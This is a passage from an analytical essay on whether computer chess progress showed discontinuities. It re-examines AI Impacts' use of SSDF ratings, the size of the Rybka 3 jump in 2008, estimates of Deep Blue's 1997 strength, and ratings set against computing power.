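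Neither problem affects a discontinuity measured on SSDF's scale. Cutting every rating by the same amount leaves the gains unchanged. If every gap is 20% too wide, the new gain and the prior rate are both 20% too large, so their ratio is the same. Only an uneven distortion would matter, and there is some sign of one. ChessBase's *Computers vs computers and humans* found that the strongest computers did progressively worse than expected against people once their rating advantage passed 100 points. Converting the list to human ratings could therefore shrink the gains at the top more than those lower down. AI Impacts made no such conversion, so its conclusion applies to engines playing engines.

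### Machines missing from the list

The SSDF list included dedicated chess computers, which were sold only for playing chess. Every leader from 1984 to 1991 was a machine of this kind. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* still reports on a new one, which ran Komodo 12.1 and reached a rating of 3177 after its first 100 games.

SSDF's members tested only machines that they owned or that a manufacturer would lend them, so some machines were missing from the list. In its 1995 answers, SSDF explained that the TASC R30, an exclusive chess computer that had sold poorly in Sweden, had no rating because neither TASC nor any retailer would lend one. The R30 was added later, and the February 2019 list rates it at 2273. The same list rates Mephisto Genius 2.0, the leader for 1993, at 2237. The difference is within the margins of error, so the R30's omission probably did little harm.

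The absence of Deep Blue is a much more serious gap. Neither it nor its predecessor Deep Thought is among the 278 highest-rated entries of February 2019, which go down to 2027 points. Swedish hobbyists could not borrow IBM's machine to play a few hundred games at home. The list records the best chess engine available to enthusiasts, and until 1997 the strongest chess computer in the world may have been one they could not get. The list's 1997 entry, HIARCS 6.0 at 2418, therefore doesn't show how strong Deep Blue was. Readers who take AI Impacts' verdict as evidence that Deep Blue was no great leap are relying on data that doesn't include it.

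### Other starting years and a line of best fit

The rating rose 196 points between the first two year-ends. Starting the trend in 1984 includes this jump, which raises the prior rate for every later year and makes later gains look smaller by comparison. Dropping the 1984 rating lowers the prior rate for 1997 from 58.8 to 46.4 points a year.

The table below compares the ratings from four years with several trends. The last column shows how far each new rating is above or below a least-squares line through all the earlier year-end ratings, divided by the line's slope to convert it into years. The line already accounts for elapsed time, so it doesn't need to be subtracted.

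| Year tested | Trend from 1984 | Trend from 1985 | Trend from 1990 | Last five years only | Line of best fit from 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| 1999 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 2008 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 7.6 | 4.0 |
| 2018 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 | −1.0 |

The 1997 result stays below two years on every trend, and HIARCS 6.0 is even 24 points below the line of best fit. The 2008 result depends most on the choice of trend. If the trend starts in 2002, after which the leaders had gained only about 35 points a year, the result is 7.6 years, nearly twice AI Impacts' figure but still short of ten. The slopes of the fitted lines also vary less than the end-point averages. Across the four tests, the slopes range from 52.6 to 54.1 points a year, while the averages from 1984 range from 53.8 to 59.2.

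An exponential curve would be a poor choice for these ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every engine's rating doesn't change the predicted game results, but it does change the logarithms of the ratings, which an exponential trend depends on. Measured against an exponential trend from 1984, the 2008 discontinuity is 2.8 years of progress with the original ratings and 3.2 years with the added points. Against a straight line, it is 4.3 years in both cases.

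Among trends at least five years long, only one produces a discontinuity. If the trend starts in 2008, Komodo 7.0's rating in 2014 is a discontinuity of 89 years. The record had risen by three points in the five years to 2013, from 3238 to 3241, or 0.6 points a year, and Komodo 7.0 then added 54. Shorter trends produce a few more discontinuities. For example, Rybka 1.2 in 2006 is ten years ahead if the trend starts in 2003, because Shredder had gained only 17 points in the two years before Rybka.

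The 89-year result depends on an overestimate of Deep Rybka 3's rating in 2008. SSDF rated it 3238 that year, but the rating had fallen to 3194 by February 2019 as more games came in. That month's list has Komodo 5.1 at 3245 and Komodo 7 at 3270. These ratings give a pace of 10.2 points a year from 2008 to 2013 and a gain of 25 points for Komodo 7, which reduces the 2014 discontinuity from 89 years to 1.5.

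## Rybka 3 and new hardware in 2008

The highest rating on SSDF's list rose by 303 points between the end of 2007 and the end of 2008, from 2935 to 3238. The gain was less than 200 points in every other year of the series. The leading program changed from Rybka 2.3.1 to Deep Rybka 3, the multi-processor version of a new release of Vasik Rajlich's engine. The computer it ran on also changed, from a 1200 MHz Athlon to a 2.4 GHz Intel Q6600 with four processor cores.

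### Two published sizes

AI Impacts has published two estimates of this jump. Its 2018 page on discontinuities and general AI uses the chess ratings to illustrate what a discontinuity is. There it dates the jump to 2007 and estimates its size at "a bit over five years of progress at previous rates". On its 2020 chess page, AI Impacts dates the jump to 2008, estimates its size at four years, and calls it minor because it falls below the ten-year threshold.

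The year-end ratings can account for both sizes of the jump. At the prior rate of 56.7 points a year, the gain equals 5.3 years of progress, or 4.3 after subtracting the year that passed.

The 2018 page defines the size of a discontinuity as the years of past progress needed to produce the same improvement. It does not mention subtracting the time that passed, as the later methodology does. The simplest explanation is therefore that the two figures describe the same gain before and after that subtraction.

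Another method also gives about five years. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, described SSDF's progress from 1985 to 2007 as fairly smooth, at 50 points a year. At that rate the gain equals 6.1 years of progress, or 5.1 after subtracting one year. AI Impacts gives the 2018 figure without showing a calculation, so either method could have produced it.

The date is harder to explain. Rybka 2.3.1 beat the 2006 record by only 33 points in 2007, and SSDF released the list with Deep Rybka 3 at 3238 on 26 September 2008. If someone had entered 3238 under 2007 by mistake, the gain over 2006 would be 336 points. That is 5.8 years of progress, or 4.8 after the subtraction, and neither is a bit over five. A possible explanation, though only a guess, is that the 2018 page dates the jump to 2007 because the steep segment starts there on a line chart.

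### Separating the program from the computer

SSDF had used the Athlon for its leading entries since 2001, and critics complained that its computers were out of date. The Q6600 had twice the clock speed and four times as many cores, and ran a 64-bit operating system instead of a 32-bit one. Grace pointed out that the jump coincided exactly with the new computer, which suggests a hardware effect, and also with Deep Rybka 3 taking the lead, which suggests a software effect.

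She separated the effects of the new program and the new hardware. The average program on SSDF's list gained about 120 points when the hardware changed. The two other large lists, CCRL and CEGT, kept the same hardware and also jumped at about that time, but by roughly 120 points less than SSDF's. She concluded that the program and the computer had each produced a large jump. AI Impacts quotes this explanation in a note, but its four-year figure still includes the gain from hardware.

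Removing 120 points from the gain leaves 183, which is worth 3.2 years at the old rate, or a discontinuity of 2.2 years. But 120 is an average, and programs differed in how much they gained from the new machine. A later SSDF list, reproduced in ChessBase's *rybka fritz lead on the computer rating lists*, includes four programs that the testers had run on both computers:

| Program | Athlon 1200 MHz | Q6600 2.4 GHz | Gain |
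|---|---|---|---|
| Fritz 11 | 2919 | 3085 | 166 |
| Rybka 3 | 3066 | 3227 | 161 |
| Shredder 11 | 2913 | 3043 | 130 |
| Junior 10.1 | 2857 | 2981 | 124 |

Rybka 3 gained more than the average partly because it benefited more from 64-bit processing. A chessboard has 64 squares, so an engine can store one yes-or-no fact about each square in a single 64-bit number, but only some engines were built to use this. Schüle (2008), in *CEGT*, compared the 64-bit and 32-bit versions of eight engines in October 2008. Zappa Mexico II gained 84 points, Rybka 3 gained 54, and Deep Shredder 11 lost three. The eight engines gained 28 points on average, close to the 30 Grace had assumed.

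On Schüle's list, the 64-bit Rybka 3 has ratings of 3110 on one processor, 3162 on two and 3201 on four, a gain of 91 points from one to four. Together with the 54 points for 64-bit processing, that accounts for 145 points of the 161-point hardware gain, leaving only 16 for the doubled clock speed. Grace's own breakdown also left little for clock speed, between 0 and 30 points, whereas forum users generally credited a doubling with about 60. The margins of error on the two Rybka 3 ratings are wide enough to account for the shortfall, since the true hardware gain could plausibly be anywhere from 100 to 220 points.

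The cleanest comparison of the programs is on the old Athlon, where Rybka 3 was rated 141 points above Rybka 2.3.1. The program therefore accounts for a little under half of the jump on this list, and the computer for a little over half. At 56.7 points a year, 141 points is a discontinuity of 1.5 years.

Comparing the two programs on the new computer would give a different split. The Q6600 entries that ChessBase reproduces don't include Rybka 2.3.1, but if it had gained the average 120 points from the new computer, Rybka 3 would have been 182 points ahead. The software share is therefore between about 140 and 180 points, depending on which computer is used for the comparison.

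A software gain should also be divided by a software rate. From 2001 to 2007 the leaders all ran on the Athlon, and the top rating went from 2709 to 2935:

software rate = (2935 − 2709) / 6 = 37.7 points a year

software discontinuity = 141 / 37.7 − 1 = 2.7 years

Treating the margins of error on the two Athlon ratings as independent gives a gap of 85 to 197 points, and so a software discontinuity of 1.3 to 4.2 years. The range is so wide because Rybka 3 had played only 190 games on the Athlon.

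The Q6600 brought in seven years of hardware progress at once. If the testers had instead bought new computers every year, and hardware had improved evenly from 2001 to 2008, its 161 points would have added 23 points a year. The trend before 2008 would then have been 60.7 points a year (37.7 plus 23) and the 2008 gain 164 points (141 plus 23), a discontinuity of 1.7 years. Computers didn't really improve by equal steps, but the estimate suggests that more than half of the published four-year discontinuity came from the timing of SSDF's upgrade.

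### The same program on CCRL and CEGT

CCRL adjusted its time controls to one reference processor throughout 2008, so the change in hardware did not affect its ratings. *CCRL update (20th June 2008)* (2008) put Rybka 2.3.2a first on the four-processor list, 55 points ahead of Naum 3.1 and Zappa Mexico II. Eight weeks later, Banks (2008), in *CCRL 40/40, 40/4 and FRC lists updated (15-08-2008)*, reported that Rybka 3 was 110 points better than Rybka 2.3.2a after almost 500 games, and 160 ahead of its competitors, close to the 165 expected from adding 55 and 110.

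CEGT's testers found a smaller gain on their separate list for games at 40 moves in 120 minutes, the same pace as SSDF's. Schüle (2008) wrote in a November *CEGT* update that Rybka 3 was around 80 points above the previous version on that list after 633 games on four processors. He added that the testers played all Rybka's games in real time instead of adapting them to CEGT's benchmark computer, so the hardware may not have been strictly equal.

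The table converts each gain into years and subtracts one year in every case. The calculation uses SSDF's two rates because CCRL and CEGT had existed for only about three years, too short a time to establish good trends of their own.

| Comparison | Gain in points | Discontinuity at 56.7 a year | Discontinuity at 37.7 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSDF, new program on new computer | 303 | 4.3 | not like for like |
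| SSDF, both programs on the Athlon | 141 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| CCRL, four processors | 110 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| CEGT, 40 moves in 120 minutes | 80 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

Rybka 3 was thus a good release that came anywhere from five months to more than four years ahead of schedule, or more than five years ahead if the elapsed time is not subtracted. The estimates of 2.7 and 1.9 years are the most defensible for the program alone, because they compare software gains with a software trend under stable conditions.

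Even after the effect of hardware is removed, the lists disagree about how much the program improved, for several possible reasons. SSDF's previous leader was Rybka 2.3.1, while CCRL's testers compared Rybka 3 with the later 2.3.2a, so CCRL's gap leaves out any improvement between those two versions. The number of processors may also matter. In *CCRL update (15th May 2009)*, Banks (2009) rates Rybka 3 above an older free version, Rybka 2.2n2, by 162 points on one processor but only 122 on four. That difference is within the margins of error, but its direction would help explain why SSDF's single-processor Athlon produced a larger gap than CCRL's four-processor test.

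CCRL also calculates its ratings differently. In Schröder's (2021) TalkChess thread, *ELO progression by year, period 2006-2021*, the engine developer Larry Kaufman explained that CCRL's software, BayesElo, produces smaller rating gaps than the usual Elo formula when many games are drawn. He thought the gaps had been perhaps 10% smaller until a few years earlier. Correcting for this would raise CCRL's 110 points for 2008 to about 122. It would not explain CEGT's lower figure, because according to Schröder, CEGT uses a program that follows the normal formula, at least as of 2021.

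The gains in these direct comparisons between versions are also smaller than the jumps Grace saw when she plotted the top rating on archived copies of each list. On CEGT's fast list, at 40 moves in four minutes, the top rating jumped by about 200 points at the end of 2008, and then the ratings of all the top engines dropped by about 200 at the start of 2012. She attributed the drop to a change in CEGT's methods, since older programs don't get worse. She considered whether the drop was correcting the 2008 jump, but decided that the jump was real because the CCRL and SSDF ratings had jumped at the same time.

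The testers' posts partly support her. Rybka 3 was clearly a large improvement on all three lists, but a gain of 80 points on CEGT's slow list is hard to reconcile with 200 on its fast one. The time control may explain some of the difference, and some of the 200 points may have come from a change of scale that coincided with the new program. Comparing two versions on the same list on the same day avoids this problem.

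### The five years that Grace excepted

Grace wrote in 2013 that chess progress had been smooth on the scale of years since the 1960s, "except for the past five". Grace also wrote that virtually all the progress since 2006 seemed to have come in one jump. The five-year exception covers both the jump and the flat period after it. SSDF recorded no new high from 2009 to 2012, and CCRL's top rating barely moved at first, with Rybka 3 on four processors going from 3232 points in May 2009 to 3234 in *CCRL 40/40 and Blitz Ratings updated (28th August 2009)* (2009).

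On SSDF's list, the flat period almost exactly cancelled the jump. At the earlier rate of 56.7 points a year, the top rating would have reached 3238 in the spring of 2013. Komodo 5.1 led at the end of that year with 3241, 34 points below the earlier trend. A researcher who had ratings only for 2007 and 2013 would calculate an average gain of 51 points a year and see nothing unusual.

The flat period may partly reflect which engines SSDF ranked. Grace called Houdini the top-rated chess program in 2013, but it never appears among SSDF's year-end leaders. Its author, Robert Houdart, credited two open-source engines, IPPOLIT and Stockfish, for much of its strength. Grace looked for a burst of progress from this sharing of code and found none in the ratings. Yet the CCRL figures she cites for 2013 put the best engine, Komodo CCT, about 50 points above Rybka 4.1 on the same number of processors,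 which suggests that some progress continued after Rybka 3, though more slowly than before. CCRL's later ratings are an imperfect record of this progress, because Banks told her that the jumps towards the end of her chart most likely came from the group's experiments with its rating methods.

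## Deep Blue in 1997

Deep Blue was almost certainly never on SSDF's list, so the list's smooth rise through 1997 is only indirect evidence about the match. Measuring any jump directly requires ratings for Deep Blue and whatever came before it, and a rate of progress to divide the difference by.

None of the three is easy to get. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), the IBM team's account of the machine, reports that the full 1996 version played only six games under tournament conditions, all against Kasparov. The 1997 version played six more and won the match, after which IBM turned down a rematch and dismantled it. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* points out that designers in this period could count on at most a dozen standard-time games against people for any major version of a machine. The American chess federation calls a rating provisional if it rests on 25 games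 or fewer.

### The rating implied by the match

Deep Blue won two games, drew three and lost one. A score of 3½ from 6 is 58.3%, and the formula for match results turns that into a gap:

D = −400 × log₁₀(1/0.583 − 1) = 58 points

*Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports that Kasparov's rating had just reached a record 2820. Adding 58 gives Deep Blue a performance rating of 2878.

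Six games give only a rough estimate of Deep Blue's strength. Its results were 1, 1, ½, ½, ½ and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.34 points per game. Dividing by the square root of six gives a standard error of 0.14, so the 95% range for its true expected score is about 0.31 to 0.86. In rating terms, that is from 140 points below Kasparov to 313 above him, or 2680 to 3133. This 453-point range equals about nine years of progress at 50 points a year. It is also too narrow, because the method assumes a larger sample. The usual correction for small samples widens it to roughly 250 points below Kasparov to 660 above him.

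A player weaker than Kasparov could also have won the match. If two equal players draw half their games, each has a 39% chance of scoring at least 3½ out of 6. A machine rated 100 points below Kasparov would still do so about one time in ten.

Half a point in the match score changes the rating estimate by about 60 points, or roughly a year of progress, and several games could easily have ended differently. Kasparov resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn. Had he drawn it, the match would have ended 3–3 and Deep Blue's performance rating would have been 2820. Later analysis showed that he also missed at least one win in the fourth game. Had he won that game as well, Deep Blue would have scored 2½, for a performance rating of 2762. Deep Blue could also have drawn the first game after the queens came off, which alone would have raised its performance rating to 2940.

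With results as spread out as these, narrowing the margin of error to 50 rating points either way would take about 93 games. The ten-game rematch that Kasparov demanded would have left a margin of about 150 points.

### Other estimates of its strength

The 1996 match, which Kasparov won 4–2, gives a rating for the earlier machine. *Performancerating of Kasparov and Deep Blue in their matches*, by the forum user JBNielsen, analyses game records that list Kasparov at 2785 that year. Deep Blue's score of 2 out of 6 puts its performance 120 points lower, at 2665. The 95% range, by the same method as before, is about 2210 to 2880. The top of this range just reaches the 1997 estimate, so the twelve games from the two matches don't rule out no improvement at all.

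There are reasons to think that it had. IBM increased the number of chess chips from 216 to 480 and roughly doubled the search speed. Campbell and colleagues also redesigned the evaluation function, the part of the machine that scores a position, and spent most of the time between the matches on it. At SSDF's estimate of 70 points for a doubling of speed, the faster search would account for about a third of the 213-point gain, and the better evaluation would have to account for the rest.

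Deep Blue Jr., a smaller version of the machine that ran on 24 chips, provides a little more evidence from practice matches against grandmasters. Before the 1996 match it scored 2½ out of 6 against three of them, and before the 1997 match it scored 3 out of 4 against two others. If both groups were equally strong, the improvement is about 250 points, but that estimate is based on only ten games.

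Schaeffer and Plaat also saw a much better Deep Blue than the year before, with fewer and less serious errors. They still answered "No, at least not yet" to the question of whether it was better than the best human players. In their view, Kasparov played better chess but failed to convert his chances. They added that IBM had paid for the match instead of qualifying for it, so Deep Blue had never faced the other top grandmasters. They thought Karpov's style might have given it trouble.

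Researchers can also rate players by their moves instead of their results. A six-game match contains about 200 moves by each side, far more data than six scores. Regan analysed the moves with the engine Rybka 3 and used a model trained on thousands of human games to turn each player's accuracy into a rating. JBNielsen ran a simpler analysis with Rybka 4, at 30 seconds a move, and advised readers not to take it too seriously.

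| Method | Deep Blue, 1996 | Deep Blue, 1997 | Change | Discontinuity at 50 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match score and Kasparov's rating | 2665 | 2878 | +213 | 3.1 years |
| Regan, from the moves | 2915 ± 200 | 2850 ± 190 | −65 | −2.5 years |
| JBNielsen, from the moves | 2713 | 2837 | +124 | 1.3 years |

The last column subtracts the 1.2 years between the matches. The three methods give similar ratings for 1997, within 41 points of one another, but not all of them show a jump from 1996.

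I would not rely on the move-based figures for Deep Blue's absolute strength. Both methods rate it above Kasparov in 1996, when it lost by two points. Regan puts Kasparov at only 2610 that year and 2585 in 1997, and JBNielsen has him near 2660 both times. A forum member called the higher rating for the loser of the 1996 match "obviously wrong". The likely cause is the use of an engine to judge the moves. Regan acknowledges that his ratings really measure similarity to Rybka 3, and another engine probably plays more like Rybka than a person does. Single games can also swing the results. In the first game of 1996, JBNielsen's method gave Deep Blue 3123 and Kasparov 2168, which accounts for much of Deep Blue's average.

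The roboticist Hans Moravec's 1998 chart, as Regan describes it, rates Deep Blue lower, at 2700 to 2750, well below the line through its predecessors.

In 1990, team members Hsu and Campbell and two colleagues projected that a successor to Deep Thought would reach 3400 by searching 14 or 15 moves deep (counting each side's move separately) with longer extensions. Had Deep Blue reached that rating in 1997, it would have been 735 points above the 1996 machine, a discontinuity of 13.5 years at 50 points a year. A group led by Hans Berliner argued in the same year as the projection that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce world championship play in the foreseeable future. Deep Blue's performance fell between the two forecasts. In 1997 it searched an average of about 12 moves deep in three minutes, before extensions. A HackerNoon post claims that the machine's creators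 had placed it near Kasparov's level of 2800 before the first match, but the claim is second-hand and the result of that match hardly supports it.

### Ratings before 1997

In 1988 Deep Thought, which Hsu, Campbell and others built at Carnegie Mellon University, became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. It earned a rating of 2552, but it may have been nearer 2450 on FIDE's scale. Most computer ratings before about 1990 came from American tournaments, and American ratings ran about 100 points above FIDE's.

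Regan's move-based ratings for Deep Thought are inconclusive. He rated seven sets of its games from 1988 and 1989, and the results range from 2265 ± 815, for two losses to Kasparov, to 2955 ± 245, for five games against three masters. Deep Thought 2, an improved version that played in public from 1991 to 1995, is near 2700 on Moravec's chart.

The data are even sparser before Deep Thought, but several people have estimated long-run trends from them. In 1994, L. Stephen Coles calculated that the best computer had gained about 40 points a year since 1960. Grace estimated a gain of around 50 points a year over four decades, using several sources, including a chart that Luke Muehlhauser compiled in 2011. Moravec's series rises from 800 in 1957 to about 2700 in 1994, or 51 points a year.

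These curves share a few sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Muehlhauser's chart has thirteen ratings for machines up to and including Deep Blue, ten from Moravec's book *Robot* and three from a Computer Museum report. He took his later ratings from Wikipedia's table of SSDF leaders, which AI Impacts also used. He deleted a few entries to avoid clutter and said they weren't outliers.

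AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) reports looking for the sources of Moravec's and Coles's numbers without finding them. The two curves also differ in the early years. Coles has a machine above 1000 in about 1950, several years before anyone had written a complete chess program. His chart seems to place the present at around 1993, in which case the part after that is a forecast. Later series can be just as informal. Our World in Data, for example, copied its Chess.com figures by hand from a video.

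Ratings for one machine could differ by about 200 points, or four years of progress, as they did for Belle, a chess machine that Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Labs. Danny Kopec and Ivan Bratko rated it 2150 in 1982 after comparing its answers to 24 test positions with those of human players. Its results at the 1983 US Open corresponded to a rating of 2363, while Regan's analysis of ten of its games there gives 2180 ± 300.

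Mac Hack, an MIT program, had a rating of 1529 from American tournaments at the end of 1968. If Deep Thought's 2552 is on the same scale, the best machines gained an average of 51 points a year over the next two decades. This rough check on the long-run pace matches Grace's figure without relying on Moravec, but two ratings aren't enough to tell whether progress was steady.

### The size of the jump

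The table below compares Deep Blue's 1997 rating, taken as 2878, with the ratings of several predecessors. It gives each gap in years of progress, minus the years that had passed, at three rates: Coles's 40 points a year, Grace's 50, and the 58.8 that SSDF's leaders averaged from 1984 to 1996.

| Predecessor | Rating | Gain | Years elapsed | At 40 a year | At 50 a year | At 58.8 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
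| Deep Blue, 1996 | 2665 | 213 | 1.2 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Deep Thought 2, 1994 | 2700 | 178 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Deep Thought, 1988 | 2552 | 326 | 8.5 | −0.4 | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| Deep Thought, lowered by 100 points | 2452 | 426 | 8.5 | 2.2 | 0.0 | −1.3 |
| Rebel 8.0, best on SSDF's list in 1996 | 2337 | 541 | 0.4 | 13.1 | 10.4 | 8.8 |
| Rebel 8.0, before SSDF's 2000 cut | 2437 | 441 | 0.4 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.1 |

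Compared with IBM's earlier machines, Deep Blue was between three years late and four years early. In the table, only the comparison with Rebel 8.0 reaches ten years, and only at the slower rates of progress.

Rebel 8.0 is the wrong predecessor for AI Impacts' measure because a program on a home computer was not the best in the world in 1996. Comparing Deep Blue with it mostly measures how far IBM's hardware was ahead of a home computer. Also, Deep Blue's rating came from games against one person, while Rebel's came from thousands of games between programs.

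The choice of prior rate can also produce a ten-year jump. If a researcher used only the IBM line of machines, Deep Thought's 2552 in 1988 and Deep Blue's 2665 in 1996 would give a pace of 15.5 points a year, and the 213 points gained by 1997 would be a discontinuity of more than twelve years. If Deep Thought's rating were 100 points lower, to allow for the American scale, the pace would nearly double and the discontinuity would drop to about six years. Neither estimate is reliable, because the trend rests on two points, one of them from a six-game match.

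The uncertainty in the two match results is larger than most of these differences. With the errors in the 1996 and 1997 scores combined, the gain between the matches is 213 points, plus or minus about 305. At 50 points a year, the 1997 result could have come anywhere from three years late to nine years early. At Coles's 40 points a year, the upper end is nearly twelve years early. The match results therefore make a ten-year discontinuity unlikely but don't exclude it. They do rule out a large discontinuity, because that would have required a gain of thousands of points.

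A lower estimate for Deep Blue removes even the comparisons with Rebel. At 2725, the middle of Moravec's range, the largest figure in the table would be 9.3 years, and Deep Blue would be exactly on schedule relative to the 1996 version, assuming progress of 50 points a year.

The sparse record also affects which machine counts as the predecessor. If the 1996 match is excluded, the predecessor is Deep Thought, and Deep Blue goes from three years ahead of Grace's trend to two years behind it. Kasparov's decision to play in February 1996 therefore affects the result more than anything IBM did in the following fifteen months. AI Impacts' rule against very ambiguous data points would be a good reason to leave out Deep Blue.

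### A lead that was already there

Like Deep Blue in 1997, the strongest chess computers of the 1980s were far ahead of anything SSDF's members owned. They ran on supercomputers or custom chips. The next table gives the year in which SSDF's leader first matched each of them. The last column repeats the comparison with 100 points subtracted from the three older ratings, in case they were on the American scale.

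| Machine | Rating | Year | Year SSDF's leader matched it | Lead in years | Lead after the 100-point reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray Blitz and Belle | about 2200 | about 1983 | 1993 | 10 | 7 |
| HiTech | about 2400 | 1988 | 1997 | 9 | 7 |
| Deep Thought | 2552 | 1988 | 1999 | 11 | 10 |
| Deep Blue | 2878 | 1997 | 2006 | 9 | 9 |

The special machines were seven to eleven years ahead throughout. Deep Blue's lead was slightly shorter than Deep Thought's, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it broke away from the trend in 1997. Deep Blue's lead is a rough estimate. SSDF's leader would have caught up in 2001 if Deep Blue's rating was 2680, the bottom of its 95% range, but not until 2008 if it was 3133, the top.

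This also shows how the choice of data affects AI Impacts' verdict. If all chess computers were put into one series, the special machines would hold the record until 1997 and beyond. Home programs would hardly appear in that record before 2006, and almost every earlier point would come from the handful of uncertain ratings above. SSDF's list leaves the special machines out, so it measures progress far better, but only for home programs.

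Regan reaches a similar view by analyzing the moves played. His ratings of machines from 1978 to 2015 show steady long-run progress, despite jumps between events. He also concludes that computers were close to grandmaster strength before Deep Thought's breakthrough, and that ordinary hardware reached championship quality soon after IBM retired Deep Blue.

### When computers passed the best players

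AI Impacts notes that Deep Blue's victory doesn't imply that its Elo rating was higher than Kasparov's. It estimates that computers passed the highest human rating in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 led SSDF's list at 2902. The highest rating any person had reached by then was Kasparov's 2851. Rybka's rating also exceeds the later human record of 2882, which Magnus Carlsen set in 2014.

The 2006 date comes from comparing two rating pools whose members seldom played each other. Wikipedia's *Swedish Chess Computer Association* dates SSDF's calibration against people to 2000. If that calibration left SSDF's ratings 100 points too high, its leader would have passed 2851 in 2008, or in 2002 if the ratings were 100 points too low.

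The date of the crossing could be wrong in either direction. There are signs that SSDF rated its top programs too high on the human scale, which would make the crossing later. But in July 2000 the program Deep Junior scored 4½ out of 9 against elite grandmasters in Dortmund, a performance rating of 2703, while SSDF's top program at the end of that year was rated only 2607. This result would make the crossing earlier, though nine games leave a wide margin of error and the hardware may have differed.

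Matches against world champions suggest that the best players and programs were nearly equal a few years before 2006. Vladimir Kramnik drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz in 2002, though unusual terms helped him, including a copy of the program to practise with for months. The next year Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior and 2–2 with another version of Fritz. In November 2005, Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz in the last known win by a person against a leading program under normal tournament conditions. A year later Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2 without losing a game.

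## Ratings set against computing power, 1957 to 2019

Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, far more than any home computer could in 1997. A chart of ratings by year puts it above the home programs without showing how much of its lead came from IBM's hardware. On a chart of ratings against computing power, an engine stands out only if it plays better than expected for its computer's speed.

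Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) charted chess ratings against computing power in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, a study of chess and four other fields. Their history of chess programs runs from 1957, when Alex Bernstein's program could play a full game on an IBM mainframe, to Komodo 13.1 at the 2019 world computer championship. Until 2006 they used games between computers and people, collected from chess associations, research papers, books and enthusiasts' databases. From 2006 they used the computer championship, because by then the programs were too strong for human opponents.

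The change of source combines ratings from two different pools. If the ratings after 2006 were 100 points too high on the human scale, the estimated effect of a tenfold increase in computing power would be too high by perhaps 10 to 20 points, which is small compared with the effect itself.

### The fitted line

Thompson and colleagues measured computing power in positions examined per second. They found that ratings rose by 37.6 points a year on average and computing power by 38% a year, or about a hundred-million-fold over the whole period. Their best fit to 31 programs is

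rating = 1078 + 242 × log₁₀(positions per second)

so each tenfold increase in speed goes with 242 more points. Going from a thousand positions a second to ten thousand is worth as much as going from 100 million to a billion. Differences in computing power account for 88% of the variation in ratings.

The slope is close to those given by several older rules of thumb. When the Deep Blue team planned the hardware it needed to beat Kasparov, it assumed a gain of 200 rating points for every tenfold increase in speed. The table converts the other rules to the same units.

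| Source | Points per doubling of speed | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues, line through 31 programs | 73 | 242 |
| Deep Blue team | 60 | 200 |
| SSDF, about 1995 | 70 | 233 |
| Levy and Newborn, quoted by Grace | 77 | 257 |

The last row combines two figures from the computer chess writers David Levy and Monroe Newborn. They estimated that a program needs six times the speed to search one level deeper (one move by either side), and that each extra level adds 200 rating points.

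This agreement is odd, because the rules of thumb describe the same program on a faster computer, while the fitted line compares old programs on slow computers with new programs on fast ones. If the programs also improved, the fitted line should be much steeper than the rules. Compared with the Deep Blue team's rule, it leaves only 42 points per tenfold increase in computing power to attribute to better software.

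The 88% figure doesn't mean that hardware caused 88% of the progress, because ratings and computing power both rose for six decades, and anything else that rose steadily over that period would also track ratings closely. So Thompson and colleagues also compared changes in computing power with changes in rating. The estimate fell to 93 points per tenfold increase in computing power, with a standard error of 55, and changes in computing power explained only 3% of the variation in rating changes.

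That check is hard to interpret because it uses 82 changes, although the main regression has only 31 programs, and its typical error is 1,767 points, roughly the gap between a club player and the best engine in the world. It neither confirms the main result nor gives much reason to reject it. The authors rely more on experiments in which engineers gave the same program more computing power and it played better. They also argue that owners wouldn't have spent so much on computers without a benefit, but accept that this argument is weaker for chess after 1997, when people began using cheaper machines.

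### Deep Blue's distance from the line

Thompson and colleagues don't list the rating and speed of each program, so it isn't certain that Deep Blue is among the 31. It probably is. Their sources include the IBM team's own paper, and their chart of hardware costs peaks in 1996 and 1997. At 200 million positions a second, the fitted line predicts

1078 + 242 × log₁₀(200,000,000) = 3087

Deep Blue's performance rating against Kasparov was 2878, which is 209 points below the line's value of 3087. The typical program is about 180 points from the line, so a gap of this size is ordinary, and 3087 is still inside the 95% range for Deep Blue's true strength. If its rating were 2725, the middle of Moravec's range, it would be 362 points below the line, a more unusual gap.

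Deep Blue was, if anything, weak for its speed. On the trend line, a rating of 2878 corresponds to about 27 million positions a second, a seventh of what Deep Blue examined. One likely reason is that it divided its search among 480 chips, and Regan notes that chess programs get less than the full benefit of extra processors. He also describes an experiment by Belle's builders that found diminishing returns from searching deeper than seven levels.

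### Levels, positions and rating points

Grace pointed out in 2013 that the same improvement can look quite different depending on the scale. As a chess program's speed doubles repeatedly, she wrote, the number of levels it searches grows logarithmically, the number of positions exponentially and its Elo rating linearly. The table shows this for a program that starts at a million positions a second, assuming that each extra level takes six times the speed and that each doubling of speed adds 70 points, the SSDF figure.

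| Doublings of speed | Positions per second | Extra levels searched | Extra rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 32 million | 1.9 | 350 |
| 10 | 1 billion | 3.9 | 700 |

If speed doubles every two years, levels and rating points both rise in a straight line over time, while positions curve upwards. Grace uses different terms for levels and Elo because she measures levels against speed and Elo against the number of doublings. She is still right in general that progress slowing on one scale is speeding up on another, so a researcher has to choose the scale based on what matters about the result.

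### The hardware share of progress

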